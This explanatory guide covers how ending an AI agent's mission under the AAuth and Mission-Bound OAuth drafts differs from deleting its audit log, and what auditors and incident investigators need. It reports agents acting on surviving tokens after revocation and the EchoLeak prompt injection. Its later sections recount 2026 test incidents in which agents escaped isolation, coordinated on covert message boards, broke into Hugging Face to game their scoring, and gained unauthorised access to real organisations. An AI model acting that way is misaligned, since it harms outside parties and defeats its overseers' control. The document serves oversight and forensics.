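# Ending an AI Agent's Mission Without Erasing Its Audit Log

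## What is an AI agent mission, and what does its audit log record?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task using tools such as browsers, code and other services. A mission is a task that someone has approved for an agent, with a stated purpose and limits, and under which the agent obtains permission to act. A mission ends when the agent finishes the work, someone withdraws the approval, or the time runs out. This permanently ends the agent's authority under the mission, but it does not oblige anyone to delete the audit log, which is the ordered record of the agent's requests, its actions and the approvals it received. Some laws set a minimum time for keeping such records, data protection law limits how much personal data they may contain and for how long, and a lawsuit or an investigation can put a planned deletion on hold. An organisation can therefore cut off a finished mission's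 access at once and delete its log later, on a schedule.

Missions are a recent way to tie an AI agent's credentials to the task a user approved. A program usually gets into a service by presenting a token, a short-lived digital credential that works for that service and little else. An agent booking a holiday might collect a dozen tokens, none of which need mention the holiday. Servers issue tokens request by request under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one app into another app's data. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) points out that every token can be valid and every request in scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still on the approved task. A token can even remain valid after the approval behind it has ended. McGuinness proposes that the server issuing the tokens keep a lasting record of the approved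 task, and that every token refer to it. An auditor could then see that a flight search, a hotel booking and an email to the traveller all belonged to the same task.

AAuth, a protocol proposed by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is built around a similar object and gives sample records for most of what happens to it. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and they lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them. AAuth is at version 11, dated 25 September 2026, and its four known implementations are all self-described as exploratory. Mission-Bound OAuth is at version 00, from July 2026, and expires on 7 January 2027. The details are still changing; AAuth gained a step for recording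 that the work has changed only in version 11. For now, the two drafts offer a precise vocabulary and a set of examples, and the questions about keeping records arise for any agent, whichever protocol it uses.

### From proposal to approved mission

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example of a mission in which an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan next month for two adults, on a budget of about $5,000, and to present an itinerary before booking anything. The agent requests three tools, for searching the web, booking flights and booking hotels, and lists two websites it expects to visit. It sends the proposal to the person server, a service the user has chosen to approve missions, decide on the agent's requests and keep the log. The user can question the agent at this stage, and either the user or the server can rewrite the task.

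In the example, the approved version keeps the proposal's description and two websites but changes the list of tools that the agent may use without asking each time. The list now contains web search and a tool for reading files and pages, and no longer contains the two booking tools. The agent therefore has no standing permission to call the tools that spend money. The approval starts on 7 April 2026 and expires on 7 May.

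The person server then computes a hash of the approved text, a short string derived by a fixed mathematical procedure. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. AAuth uses a procedure called SHA-256, and the resulting 43-character string becomes the mission's name. Because the text includes the time of approval, missions for two otherwise identical holidays approved on different days get different names.

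Hardt identifies a mission by a hash of its approved text instead of a simpler reference number because the person server could later attach a reference number to some other text. Anyone who holds the approved text can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the name in the agent's tokens. This is secure only if nobody can construct a second text with the same hash. The hash covers only the approved text, not the log, so a person server could drop an inconvenient log entry without changing the mission's name.

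Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Mission*, an exploratory April draft since absorbed into the main one, traces the word "mission" to Mission Command, a military doctrine. The commander sets an objective and some constraints, and the unit works out the rest without seeking permission for each step. The agent has similar latitude. When it requests a token for a service or permission for an action such as sending an email, it names the mission, and the person server checks the request against the approved text and the log so far. A human may make the decision, or the server may delegate it to an automated service. The log is needed for these decisions as well as for audits. For example, the user asked to see an itinerary before any booking, and the server can only tell whether a booking request has come too early by checking the log.

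When plans change, AAuth adds to the record and leaves the original text unchanged. If the chosen hotel is full, the agent submits an update proposing a comparable one two blocks away. The server may accept the update itself or ask the user first. Once accepted, the update goes into the log with its own hash. Hardt therefore requires anyone auditing a mission to read the approved text together with its accepted updates, since the text alone shows only what the user agreed to at the start.

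At the end, the agent reports that it has booked flights and a hotel for 7–14 May at a total of $4,180, and the mission terminates when the user accepts the report. The next section covers the other ways a mission can end and the refusals that follow. The mission's authority expires no later than the day the travellers leave, so if the hotel has no reservation or the card statement shows a second charge, they will find out after the mission is over, when the log is the main account of what the agent did.

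### What the mission log holds

AAuth's audit log, called the mission log, consists of the exchanges between the agent and the person server during one mission. The samples below come from Hardt's draft, except the justification for a token request, which comes from the July 2026 version of the same document. Two of the samples concern a calendar and are unrelated to Japan.

| Entry | What it records | Sample |
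|---|---|---|
| Token request | Which service the agent wants to use and, optionally, why | "Find available meeting times" |
| Permission request and decision | The action, its details, and whether the server granted or denied it | Email the itinerary to the user |
| Audit record | An action the agent reports having taken, and its result | Searched for flights to Tokyo in May; found 12 options |
| Interaction with the user | Payment confirmations, questions and answers | The user agrees to a refundable option |
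| Clarification chat | The user's questions about a request, and the agent's replies | Why does the agent need to change the calendar? |
| Accepted update | A change in the work | A different hotel, two blocks away |

Some of these entries are stronger evidence than others. The person server records its own decisions when it grants a permission or issues a token, but an audit record is the agent's report of its own actions. The agent sends this report after the event, can omit the details and result fields, and is not supposed to wait for an acknowledgement. If the report never arrives, the log has a gap that may not be detectable from the log itself. In the Japan example, the web search tool is approved in advance, so the agent makes no permission request and the only entry for the search is the one the agent supplies. Hardt also concedes that the protocol does not enforce the list of approved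 tools.

The rules for consent screens require the agent's own words to be shown separately from those of the service it wants to use, because the agent, as Hardt puts it, "chooses the words and gains from being believed." An auditor has the same reason to be careful when reading the justifications in a log.

Some activity bypasses the person server. A service may run its own login for the agent or grant it access based only on its identity. In both cases, the server has no record of the activity unless the agent reports it. Hardt writes that audit records give the server a complete record of the mission, but this is true only if the agent reports everything it does.

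### What a fuller activity log adds

Answering many questions about an agent's conduct requires more than these exchanges. A fuller activity log can contain the prompts (the instructions and messages given to the AI model), the model's replies, the complete output of each tool, errors and retries, and the model version. It can also contain reasoning traces, the text that some models generate on the way to an answer, which investigators may want to examine.

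In the flight search, the mission log records that the agent found twelve options. A fuller log would list those options and their prices, so that a reader could check whether the agent passed over a cheaper one. It might also include the model's reasoning about whether the saving justified a long layover. Neither draft requires any of this. McGuinness puts the agent's plan, meaning how it divides up the task and picks its tools, outside the proposal's scope on the ground that a plan confers no authority. That is a sound reason to leave it out of an authorisation protocol, but the plan may be the most useful information for someone trying to learn why a booking went wrong.

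The fuller log is also much more intrusive. A prompt for a holiday booking can easily include passport numbers, a child's date of birth or a companion's medical needs, and a tool that reads an inbox returns other people's messages. Operators choose how much to record before they choose how long to keep it, and the amount recorded largely determines how hard the retention decision will be.

### Memory, credentials and outputs

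"Deleting the agent" or "wiping the mission" can mean deleting any of at least four things, and an operator can remove any one of them while keeping the others.

The agent's working memory is the material it uses to carry on with the task: the conversation so far, its notes, and the documents it has fetched. Some agents also store facts about the user for future tasks. Memory helps the agent act, a purpose that usually ends with the mission, while the log lets people check what the agent did. If the only copy of the prompts is in working memory, clearing the memory also destroys evidence, so an operator who wants to keep the prompts has to copy them into the log first.

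Credentials are the tokens and cryptographic keys used to gain access. In AAuth they are short-lived by design. The token that establishes an agent's identity should last no more than 24 hours, the one that tells a service whom the agent acts for lasts an hour, and the one in which a service describes the access it requires should last five minutes or less. A log can show that the server issued a token without containing one that still works. Hardt advises deployments that need durable proof to archive the signed request and the token or public key that came with it, because the keys needed to check a signature may later become publicly unavailable. An expired token in an archive no longer grants access, but a live one can be dangerous in systems where a token works for whoever holds it, so operators of such systems need to remove tokens before an entry reaches the log.

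Outputs are what the mission produced, here the flight reservation, the email, and the itinerary. Deleting the log does not cancel the flight, and if the user deletes the itinerary, the log still shows that the agent asked to send it. However, the log can sometimes contain a copy of an output, because a permission request can include the details that the agent means to pass to a tool. For an email, these might include the whole message, so a copy could remain in the log after the user deletes the email.

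### Who holds which records

No single party has the whole story of a mission. In a typical arrangement the records are spread over four holders.

| Holder | What it typically has | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Person server | The approved text, the mission log, the reason the mission ended | Prompts, and tool outputs beyond what the agent reported |
| Agent operator, which runs the agent's software | The approved text, prompts, tool outputs, memory, credentials | The services' internal records |
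| Model provider, whose AI model generates the agent's text | The model's inputs and outputs, for as long as its terms allow | Approval decisions, unless they appear in a prompt |
| Services the agent used | Bookings, payments, their own access logs, the mission's hash | The approved text |

In Mission-Bound OAuth, the server that issues the tokens keeps the mission instead of the person server. One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company might run the person server and the agents for all its staff, which would leave most of the evidence in one place and under one deletion policy. A private user who rents an agent and uses a separate person server has records with several businesses, each with its own terms.

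In AAuth, the services see only the mission's hash and the name of the person server that approved it. The hotel site does not learn from these that the booking belongs to a $5,000 trip for two. An investigator who obtains records from both the hotel site and the person server can still match them through the hash, and two services that shared their records could do the same. McGuinness openly accepts the same exposure because a stable identifier lets an auditor tie scattered evidence to one approved mission, and a version that prevented such linking would work against that aim.

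The person server holds the records most sensitive for the user, because each authorisation request that passes through it identifies the service and the mission concerned. Hardt requires those who build one to apply "appropriate" access controls and data retention policies, but sets no specific retention period. The user may move to another person server at any time, but the old one keeps the logs of the missions it approved until they are deleted under its own policy.

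## What does ending a mission switch off, and what does it leave in place?

Ending a mission stops the agent from obtaining any more authority for that task. It does not cancel a flight the agent has already booked or delete the log. Tokens the agent collected earlier may keep working for up to an hour, so the agent can sometimes act after its mission is over, and the mission log may not include those actions.

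### How a mission ends in AAuth

In version 11 of AAuth, a mission is either active or terminated. Hardt doesn't allow a terminated mission to be reactivated, so if the work needs to continue, the agent has to propose a new one. The person server stores a reason for the termination next to the approved text, and the draft defines five reasons.

| Reason | What happened | How it might arise in the Japan example |
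|---|---|---|
| Completed | The user accepted the agent's final report | The user is happy with the bookings |
| Revoked | The user, the agent or an authorised administrator withdrew the mission | The user calls the trip off |
| Expired | The approval reached its end date | 7 May arrives and the agent has found no hotel |
| Superseded | Another approved mission replaced this one | The trip turns into a month in Korea |
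| Administrative | An authorised administrator ended it under local policy | An employer closes a former employee's account |

A server may use other reasons too. Software that does not recognise one must still treat the mission as terminated.

Suppose the user revokes the mission at 14:00. The server changes the state to terminated and stores the reason. At 14:03 the agent, which may not yet know, requests a token for the hotel site and names the mission. The server refuses with an error called "mission_terminated" and can include the reason. The agent gets the same refusal if it requests permission to send an email, asks the user a question, proposes an update or tries to log an action. It must then stop acting on the mission. All five reasons produce the same error, so the agent's software has to recognise only one. The reason helps the agent decide what to do next. Hardt notes that an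 expiry, unlike a revocation, invites a new proposal.

No one has to act for a mission to expire. The server must compare the current time with the end date whenever it makes a decision about the mission. The procedure for the other endings is only partly settled. Version 11 defines how an agent proposes completion, but not the commands a user or administrator would use to terminate a mission, which it leaves to a companion specification.

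AAuth currently has no standard way to pause a mission. Hardt's April draft had six mission states, including a suspended one from which a mission could resume, but version 11 dropped that state. A user who is uneasy about an agent can therefore either let the mission run while looking into it, or end the mission for good and approve another later.

### How a mission ends in Mission-Bound OAuth

McGuinness gives a mission three states: active, revoked and expired. The server issues and renews tokens only while the mission is active. The renewal check matters because OAuth applications often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential they exchange for new access tokens. The server refuses this exchange after the mission is revoked. AAuth has no refresh tokens, and an agent whose token has run out must go back through the service and the person server.

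The basic version of McGuinness's proposal has no "completed" state, although an optional companion draft adds completion and suspension. Without the companion, a successful task would presumably end as revoked or expired, so an auditor could not tell from the state alone whether the travellers got their hotel.

In both proposals, revoking one mission leaves the agent's other missions running. Revoking the Japan mission, for example, would not stop the agent from managing the user's calendar under another approval. McGuinness recommends a separate, narrow mission for each task, so a busy agent may hold many. AAuth also lets an agent obtain tokens without a mission. The company that issued the agent's identity must withdraw that identity or stop renewing it to shut out the agent itself.

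### Why the server has to remember an ended mission

A person server can return "mission_terminated" only if it still has a record of the mission. If it had erased everything at 14:00, it would respond to the request at 14:03 with "mission_not_found", the error for a mission that never existed. The server would refuse the request either way, but the agent could not tell whether the mission had been revoked or the reference was wrong, which it needs to know to decide whether to propose a new mission.

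AAuth distinguishes between these two errors only for the agent that owns the mission. Any other agent must get "mission_not_found" whether or not the mission exists, and the response must take the same time in both cases. Hardt adds this rule because a service operator that also ran an agent could otherwise submit the hash from a token and find out whether a customer's mission was still live.

In Mission-Bound OAuth the server depends on the record more directly, because it checks the mission's state before it issues or renews a token. If the record were deleted, whether the server issued a token would depend on how a programmer had chosen to handle a missing entry. Backups carry a similar risk in both systems. If an operator restores a copy of the database made at 13:00, a mission revoked at 14:00 becomes active again unless the operator also has a later list of terminations.

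To refuse requests correctly, a person server needs to keep only the mission's hash, the agent it belongs to, its state and the reason it ended. That record might take up a few hundred bytes and contain nothing about hotels or passports. Keeping the approved text and the log requires a separate justification, which has to come from the people who will use them.

Neither Hardt nor McGuinness treats termination as deletion. In Hardt's AAuth, the server changes the mission's state and adds a reason. It must also reproduce the approved text byte for byte wherever it later shows the mission for audit, which assumes the text still exists. McGuinness says revocation stops further tokens but does not undo completed actions. The introduction to that draft sets no retention period for the record and does not list deletion among the seven subjects it deliberately leaves out of scope.

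Hardt's AAuth draft requires person servers to have a retention policy but doesn't set a retention period. It says the server should not keep mission references from failed requests to a mission's own address for longer than it needs to detect abuse, but it doesn't give a number of days.

### Tokens that outlive the mission

A service usually checks a token without contacting the server that issued it. It verifies the signature with a stored public key and looks at the expiry time. This check doesn't detect whether a user revoked the mission a minute ago.

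Suppose the agent obtained a token for the flight site at 13:50 and the user revokes the mission at 14:00. AAuth allows such a token to last at most an hour. An operator could choose a shorter lifetime, such as 300 seconds.

| Token for the flight site | When it stops working | Time left after 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, issued at 13:50, no revocation message arrives | 14:50 | 50 minutes |
| One hour, issued at 13:50, the site processes a revocation message at 14:01 | 14:01 | 1 minute |
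| 300 seconds, issued at 13:50 | 13:55 | None |
| 300 seconds, issued at 13:59 | 14:04 | 4 minutes |

In the first case, the agent can do whatever the token allows at the flight site until 14:50. If the token covers bookings, the agent can make one, and the site will treat the request as valid. The agent cannot get a token for the hotel site or renew the one it has. It can still use tools on its own computer, since AAuth does not enforce the list of approved tools. A well-behaved agent will stop as soon as it receives the "mission_terminated" error, but people often revoke a mission because the agent is misbehaving.

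The person server can shorten this window by telling services which tokens it has revoked. In version 10 of AAuth, Hardt recommends that a server revoking a mission also revoke the tokens still outstanding under it. The server sends each service a signed message that identifies the token by its issuer and serial number. This works only if the service has an address for such messages, which is optional, and the message arrives. Hardt writes that "Revocation shortens exposure; it does not eliminate it," and advises deployments that need an immediate stop to issue shorter-lived tokens.

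Short token lifetimes require frequent renewals, each involving the agent, the service and the person server. An agent working steadily with one service would need twelve 300-second tokens an hour instead of one. Short lifetimes also fit poorly with the renewal advice in version 11 of AAuth, where Hardt recommends replacing a token once fewer than five minutes remain. A 300-second token would reach that point almost immediately. The draft does let an agent keep using a token until the service rejects it, but only if the request is safe to repeat, which a flight booking is not.

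In Mission-Bound OAuth, a service can wait for the token to expire or check with the issuing server whether it is still valid, which is called introspection. If the flight site checked before every booking, the window would shrink to almost nothing, but the site couldn't take bookings from agents while the issuing server was down. Introspection is optional, and a separate draft covers notifications pushed to services. McGuinness considers the basic design sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow authority, but calls for agents that take consequential actions on their own to have a second layer that checks each action as it happens.

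An AAuth mission that expires on schedule causes much less of a problem, because the person server is not allowed to issue access tokens that outlast it. The Japan approval runs until 14:30 on 7 May, so a token issued at 14:10 that day can last at most 20 minutes. An early ending is harder to handle, even when the mission succeeds, because nobody knew the end time when the tokens were issued. If the user accepts the final report at 14:00, a token issued at 13:50 keeps its original expiry time.

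The agent's operator can disable the agent's access tokens without help from the services by destroying its private signing key. An AAuth token works only together with that key, so when the agent changes its key, every access token tied to the old one stops working. However, an agent may use one key for several missions, and all of them would need new tokens. Destroying the key also achieves nothing if an intruder has already copied it.

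Access that bypasses the person server is outside the mission. If a service admits the agent on its identity alone, the recommendation to revoke tokens issued under the mission does not cover the identity token, which the agent may also be using for other work. A service that runs its own login for the agent may keep the session open until someone closes it at that service.

An agent can start sub-agents, temporary agents that handle part of the work, such as comparing hotel prices. In version 10, a sub-agent cannot contact the person server directly, and its parent obtains tokens for it. If the user withdraws the parent's authority, the sub-agent's next request fails, but Hardt lets its existing tokens remain valid for up to an hour. Each sub-agent has its own signing key, so destroying the parent's key does not disable the sub-agent.

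### The late-report gap

At 14:20 the agent uses its surviving token to book a flight, and the flight site records the booking. When the agent reports the booking to the person server, the server refuses the report, because version 11 of AAuth requires it to return an error for any audit report on a mission that is no longer active. The booking may then appear in the flight site's log but not in the mission log. This is an inference from Hardt's rules on tokens and audit reports, and an operator could design a server that avoids this gap.

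The rule can also exclude actions that the agent took while it still had permission. If the agent books a flight at 13:59:58 and its report arrives at 14:00:01, the server rejects the report. The agent may not notice, because it is not supposed to wait for a reply to an audit report. The log would then have no record of the booking, and an auditor who found it in the flight site's records could easily mistake it for an unauthorised one.

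When a mission is completed, the agent can easily prevent this by sending its remaining reports and checking that the server has acknowledged them before it proposes completion. The agent gets no such warning before a revocation.

One reason to refuse late reports is that an agent just stopped for misconduct should not be able to keep adding its own version of events to the log. But the server can refuse a report and still keep a copy. The operator could put late reports in a separate file, stamped with their arrival time and marked as received after termination. That preserves the information without treating it as part of the approved work. The operator would need to exempt this file from any rule that quickly strips mission references from failed requests, or nobody could match the reports to the mission later.

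The flight site's own log remains the better evidence of what happened there, since it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. If the site logs the mission's hash, it can find the relevant entries, but an investigator first has to know to ask the site.

### What to record when a mission ends

In Hardt's design, the person server records why a mission ended. The reason alone omits a lot. For example, "revoked" can mean that the user, an administrator or the agent itself withdrew the mission. A fuller termination record for the Japan trip might look like this.

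| Item | Sample entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The user, through the person server's website | Shows who made the decision |
| When | Revoked at 14:00:00; flight site confirmed at 14:01:10 | Separates actions taken before and after |
| Why | Revoked: "tried to book before showing an itinerary" | Gives software a category and people an explanation |
| Outstanding tokens | Flight site; serial number; issued 13:50, due to expire 14:50 | Shows which services might have late actions |
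| Sub-agents | One, comparing hotel prices; no live tokens | Shows which helpers could still act |
| Pending requests | Token for the hotel site, refused at 14:00 | Prevents a later approval by mistake |

The free-text explanation has a precedent in Hardt's April draft, where the sample revocation gives the reason "Agent exceeded expected scope." That draft also sketched a delegation tree, a dated list of every agent and service involved in a mission. Version 11 leaves queries about delegation to the companion specification and has no equivalent of version 10's token field that could name a sub-agent's parent. A list of sub-agents kept by the person server is therefore more useful now than it would have been a few months ago.

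The list of tokens should include those obtained by services that act as agents themselves. For example, a flight site might obtain a token to call a payment processor and charge the card. Within a mission, the request for that token goes to the person server that approved the mission, so the server can list it. The server cannot list credentials from a service's own login, so the agent's operator has to supply those.

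In the example, the record should stay open until 14:50, or until every service has confirmed the revocation. The operator can then ask the flight site for any activity after 14:00 and add the answer to the record, even if there was no activity.

### What an operator can delete at once

Neither protocol lists what to delete, but some material has little use once the agent has stopped. The clearest examples are live tokens, login sessions and any passwords the user lent to the agent. They exist to give access, and keeping them only creates something to steal. Before deleting a token, the operator should record its issuer and serial number, because a revocation message requires both. The operator can also delete a private signing key if no other mission depends on it, but the matching public key is worth keeping for checking old signatures.

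Scratch files are temporary material an agent produces during a mission, such as downloaded web pages, half-completed forms, or a copy of a passport scan made for one upload. After a successful mission, the operator can usually delete them the same day. The operator can also delete working memory, except for anything needed for the log or anything the user wants the agent to remember. A preference for aisle seats may be useful on the next trip, but a companion's passport number probably isn't.

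Some agents run in a temporary environment, and shutting it down deletes their scratch files and memory. The operator should therefore cut off the agent's access first, then copy whatever the log still lacks, and only then shut the environment down. If someone revoked the mission because the agent did something strange, the operator should keep the scratch files and memory until an investigator has looked at them. A web page that the agent downloaded at 13:48 might contain the instruction that led it to book the wrong flight.

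## What do auditors and incident investigators need after a mission has ended?

An auditor checks whether the agent stayed within its approval. An incident investigator starts from something that has gone wrong, such as a duplicate charge on a card, and must find out what happened, why, who else it affected and whether it is still going on. Both often start work after the mission is over, and they need different parts of the record.

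For the Japan trip, an auditor would compare the mission log with the approved text and its accepted updates to check whether the agent presented an itinerary before booking anything, asked before using the booking tools, and kept the total close to $5,000. The auditor can check most of this using the approval records, the permission decisions and their times. The auditor can also review a sample of missions on a schedule.

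The second charge is harder to explain, because the agent may have retried after an error message, the hotel site may have billed twice, or somebody may have stolen the card number. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the reply the agent received from the hotel site, the hotel's payment record and the part of the agent's software that handles retries. AAuth's mission log has none of this unless the agent reported it. If the software is at fault, other travellers may have paid twice too, so the investigator will also want the logs of missions that nobody has complained about.

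An agent can pass an audit and still cause an incident. For example, it might stay within budget and show the user an itinerary, which the user skims, and then book the wrong week. An organisation that keeps only the records its auditors ask for could prove that the agent had permission but could not explain the mistake. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators need both technical and organisational context. The technical context is what users asked for, what the agent did, and how its task or permissions changed. The organisational context includes design changes, documented safeguards and how people approve or escalate decisions.

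### Where the log comes into incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on responding to security incidents. The current version, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organizations use lessons from every stage to make improvements. The later stages raise questions like these when applied to an agent whose mission has ended.

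| Stage | Question | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is the second charge an incident at all? | The user's complaint, the mission log, the hotel's payment record |
| Respond: analyse | What did the agent do, in what order, and why? | The fuller activity log, with times |
| Respond: contain | Can anything still act? | The termination record, with its list of live tokens and sub-agents |
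| Recover | What needs undoing, and who needs to know? | Tool outputs and the services' own records |
| Improve | Could it happen again? | Change logs, approval rules, logs of missions that went well |

Containment and analysis can conflict, as when an operator shuts down an agent's temporary environment before copying its files. NIST asks responders to collect incident data and preserve its integrity and provenance, meaning they should be able to show where each record came from and that nobody has altered it. A lawsuit or an official inquiry can make this a legal duty.

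### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and identifies the records an investigator would need to test for each. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace causes from the pilot's error back to the organisation behind the flight.

System factors are present wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen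 badly, or carried out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does. System and contextual factors help to produce cognitive errors, which come just before the harm.

Suppose the agent books flights for the wrong week. The user may have typed "next month" on the last day of March, which would be a contextual factor. The scaffolding may have cut the dates off the end of a long page before passing it to the model, which would be a system factor. Or the agent may have received the right dates and misread them. Each problem needs a different fix, but the mission log could look the same in all three cases.

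The table below condenses Ezell and colleagues' matching of records to causes.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, design documents, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, the model's replies and actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
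| Model settings, and access to the same version of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Investigators need the last row mainly for reconstruction, which means running the agent again under the same conditions. No record in the scheme is useful only for investigating cognitive errors. An operator who keeps the prompts and web pages but discards the model's replies and reasoning will know what the agent saw but have little idea how it interpreted it. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. That record might settle the question of the second charge.

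Ezell and colleagues advise developers and deployers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components by default, along with times and anonymised user and session identifiers. A published incident report could include a redacted version of these logs, while investigators could request the full one. The company would keep the complete logs for an initial period, which it could extend if an investigation required it. They don't specify how long that period should be, but they cite the precedent of Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies.

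They would allow longer retention periods from the outset where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. The Japan agent would qualify for a longer period. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under a zero data retention agreement, where the AI provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs by default, and they suggest limiting which customers can have one.

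Their worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that, when Copilot read them, could make it disclose private information without the user doing anything. This is a prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads during its work as a command.

From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input or stop the harmful output, and that the attacker had been able to place a message in an inbox that Copilot read. They could not determine which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A filter that labels outside text more clearly might help in the first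 case and do little in the second. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces to decide between the two explanations. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the repair was adequate.

The case shows convincingly what outsiders lacked, but not that investigators with every record would have agreed on a cause. Two incidents from 2026, described below, suggest that they might not have.

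### An incident as a path

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that people should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, the whole series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses that led to the harm. A conventional AI system, by contrast, may fail in a single exchange by answering a question badly. The paper concerns attacks on agents and draws on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. It adds several items to Ezell and colleagues' list: what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated work to whom, and what the agents in a group sent to one another.

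An agent's memory can carry the effects of one mission into another. For example, a web page read during the Japan trip might lead the agent to save a false note about where to send payments. The mission ends well, but months later, under another approval, the agent follows the note and pays a stranger. The second mission's log records the payment, but the web page that led to it is in the first mission's log. If the operator has deleted that log, an investigator may find the note and be unable to tell where it came from.

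Pustozerova and colleagues warn that in this kind of slow compromise, the EU's six-month minimum retention period for certain logs may end before anyone recognises the attack. They leave open how much activity before and after an incident an organisation should record.

The record needs to show both what an agent could do and what it did. An agent may have permission to use ten tools but use only two, or may have authority to act alone but still wait for a person at every step. The record also needs to describe actions in terms an investigator can use. "The agent clicked the approve button" is useful, while "the agent clicked at this position on the page" is accurate but nearly useless. A log that records all this is very large and very private, and Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance its value as evidence against data minimisation.

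### How late people notice

A default period with an optional extension works only if somebody notices the problem before the period runs out. *M-Trends 2025*, a report from Google's incident response business, Mandiant, gives detection times for ordinary computer intrusions. In the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated during 2024, the intruder was present for a median of 11 days before anyone detected it. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 when an outside party had to tell the victim. About half the intrusions went undetected for longer than the median, and the sample excludes any that were never found or that Mandiant didn't investigate.

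Delays have been longer with agents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own stored test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

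| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of the first three Claude incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 July 2026, when agents reached the internet | 19 July 2026, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate | 11 days |

If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the January run and the April ones before it had any reason to look at them. Nobody else was likely to raise the alarm. By the time it published the first disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything. The log let Anthropic warn people who had no part in the test and no way of knowing about it.

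These were tests of AI models on systems with no access to Anthropic's customer data, so keeping the transcripts intruded less on customers' privacy than keeping logs of a million holidays would. But the transcripts could still contain other people's information. In one incident, the agents extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Automatic monitoring won't eliminate the delay in detecting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. People can be slow to notice a problem, as when a traveller discovers it only on opening a card statement in June.

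### What investigators learned from the 2026 logs

OpenAI's case began before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal service since May, although most of them were supposed to work alone. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to this improvised message board. They had looked at the evidence without understanding what it meant, and OpenAI reports that its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

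On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the same service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved its storage. This ended the agents' access without erasing the records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the later rebuild of the service also cleared the message board. Without the preserved storage, the agents' messages would probably have been lost. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had built another board.

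Preserved files also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made the match from its own records alone. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own systems, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events on those systems.

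The reasoning traces changed the explanation of the attack. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated check of how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had never switched on. They went to Hugging Face largely for clues about the scoring. An investigator with only a list of commands would have had trouble working out this motive.

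OpenAI and METR both had access to the agents' written reasoning, but their accounts still emphasize different motives. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring. METR thinks that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more than finding solutions.

METR is frank about what the records lacked:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
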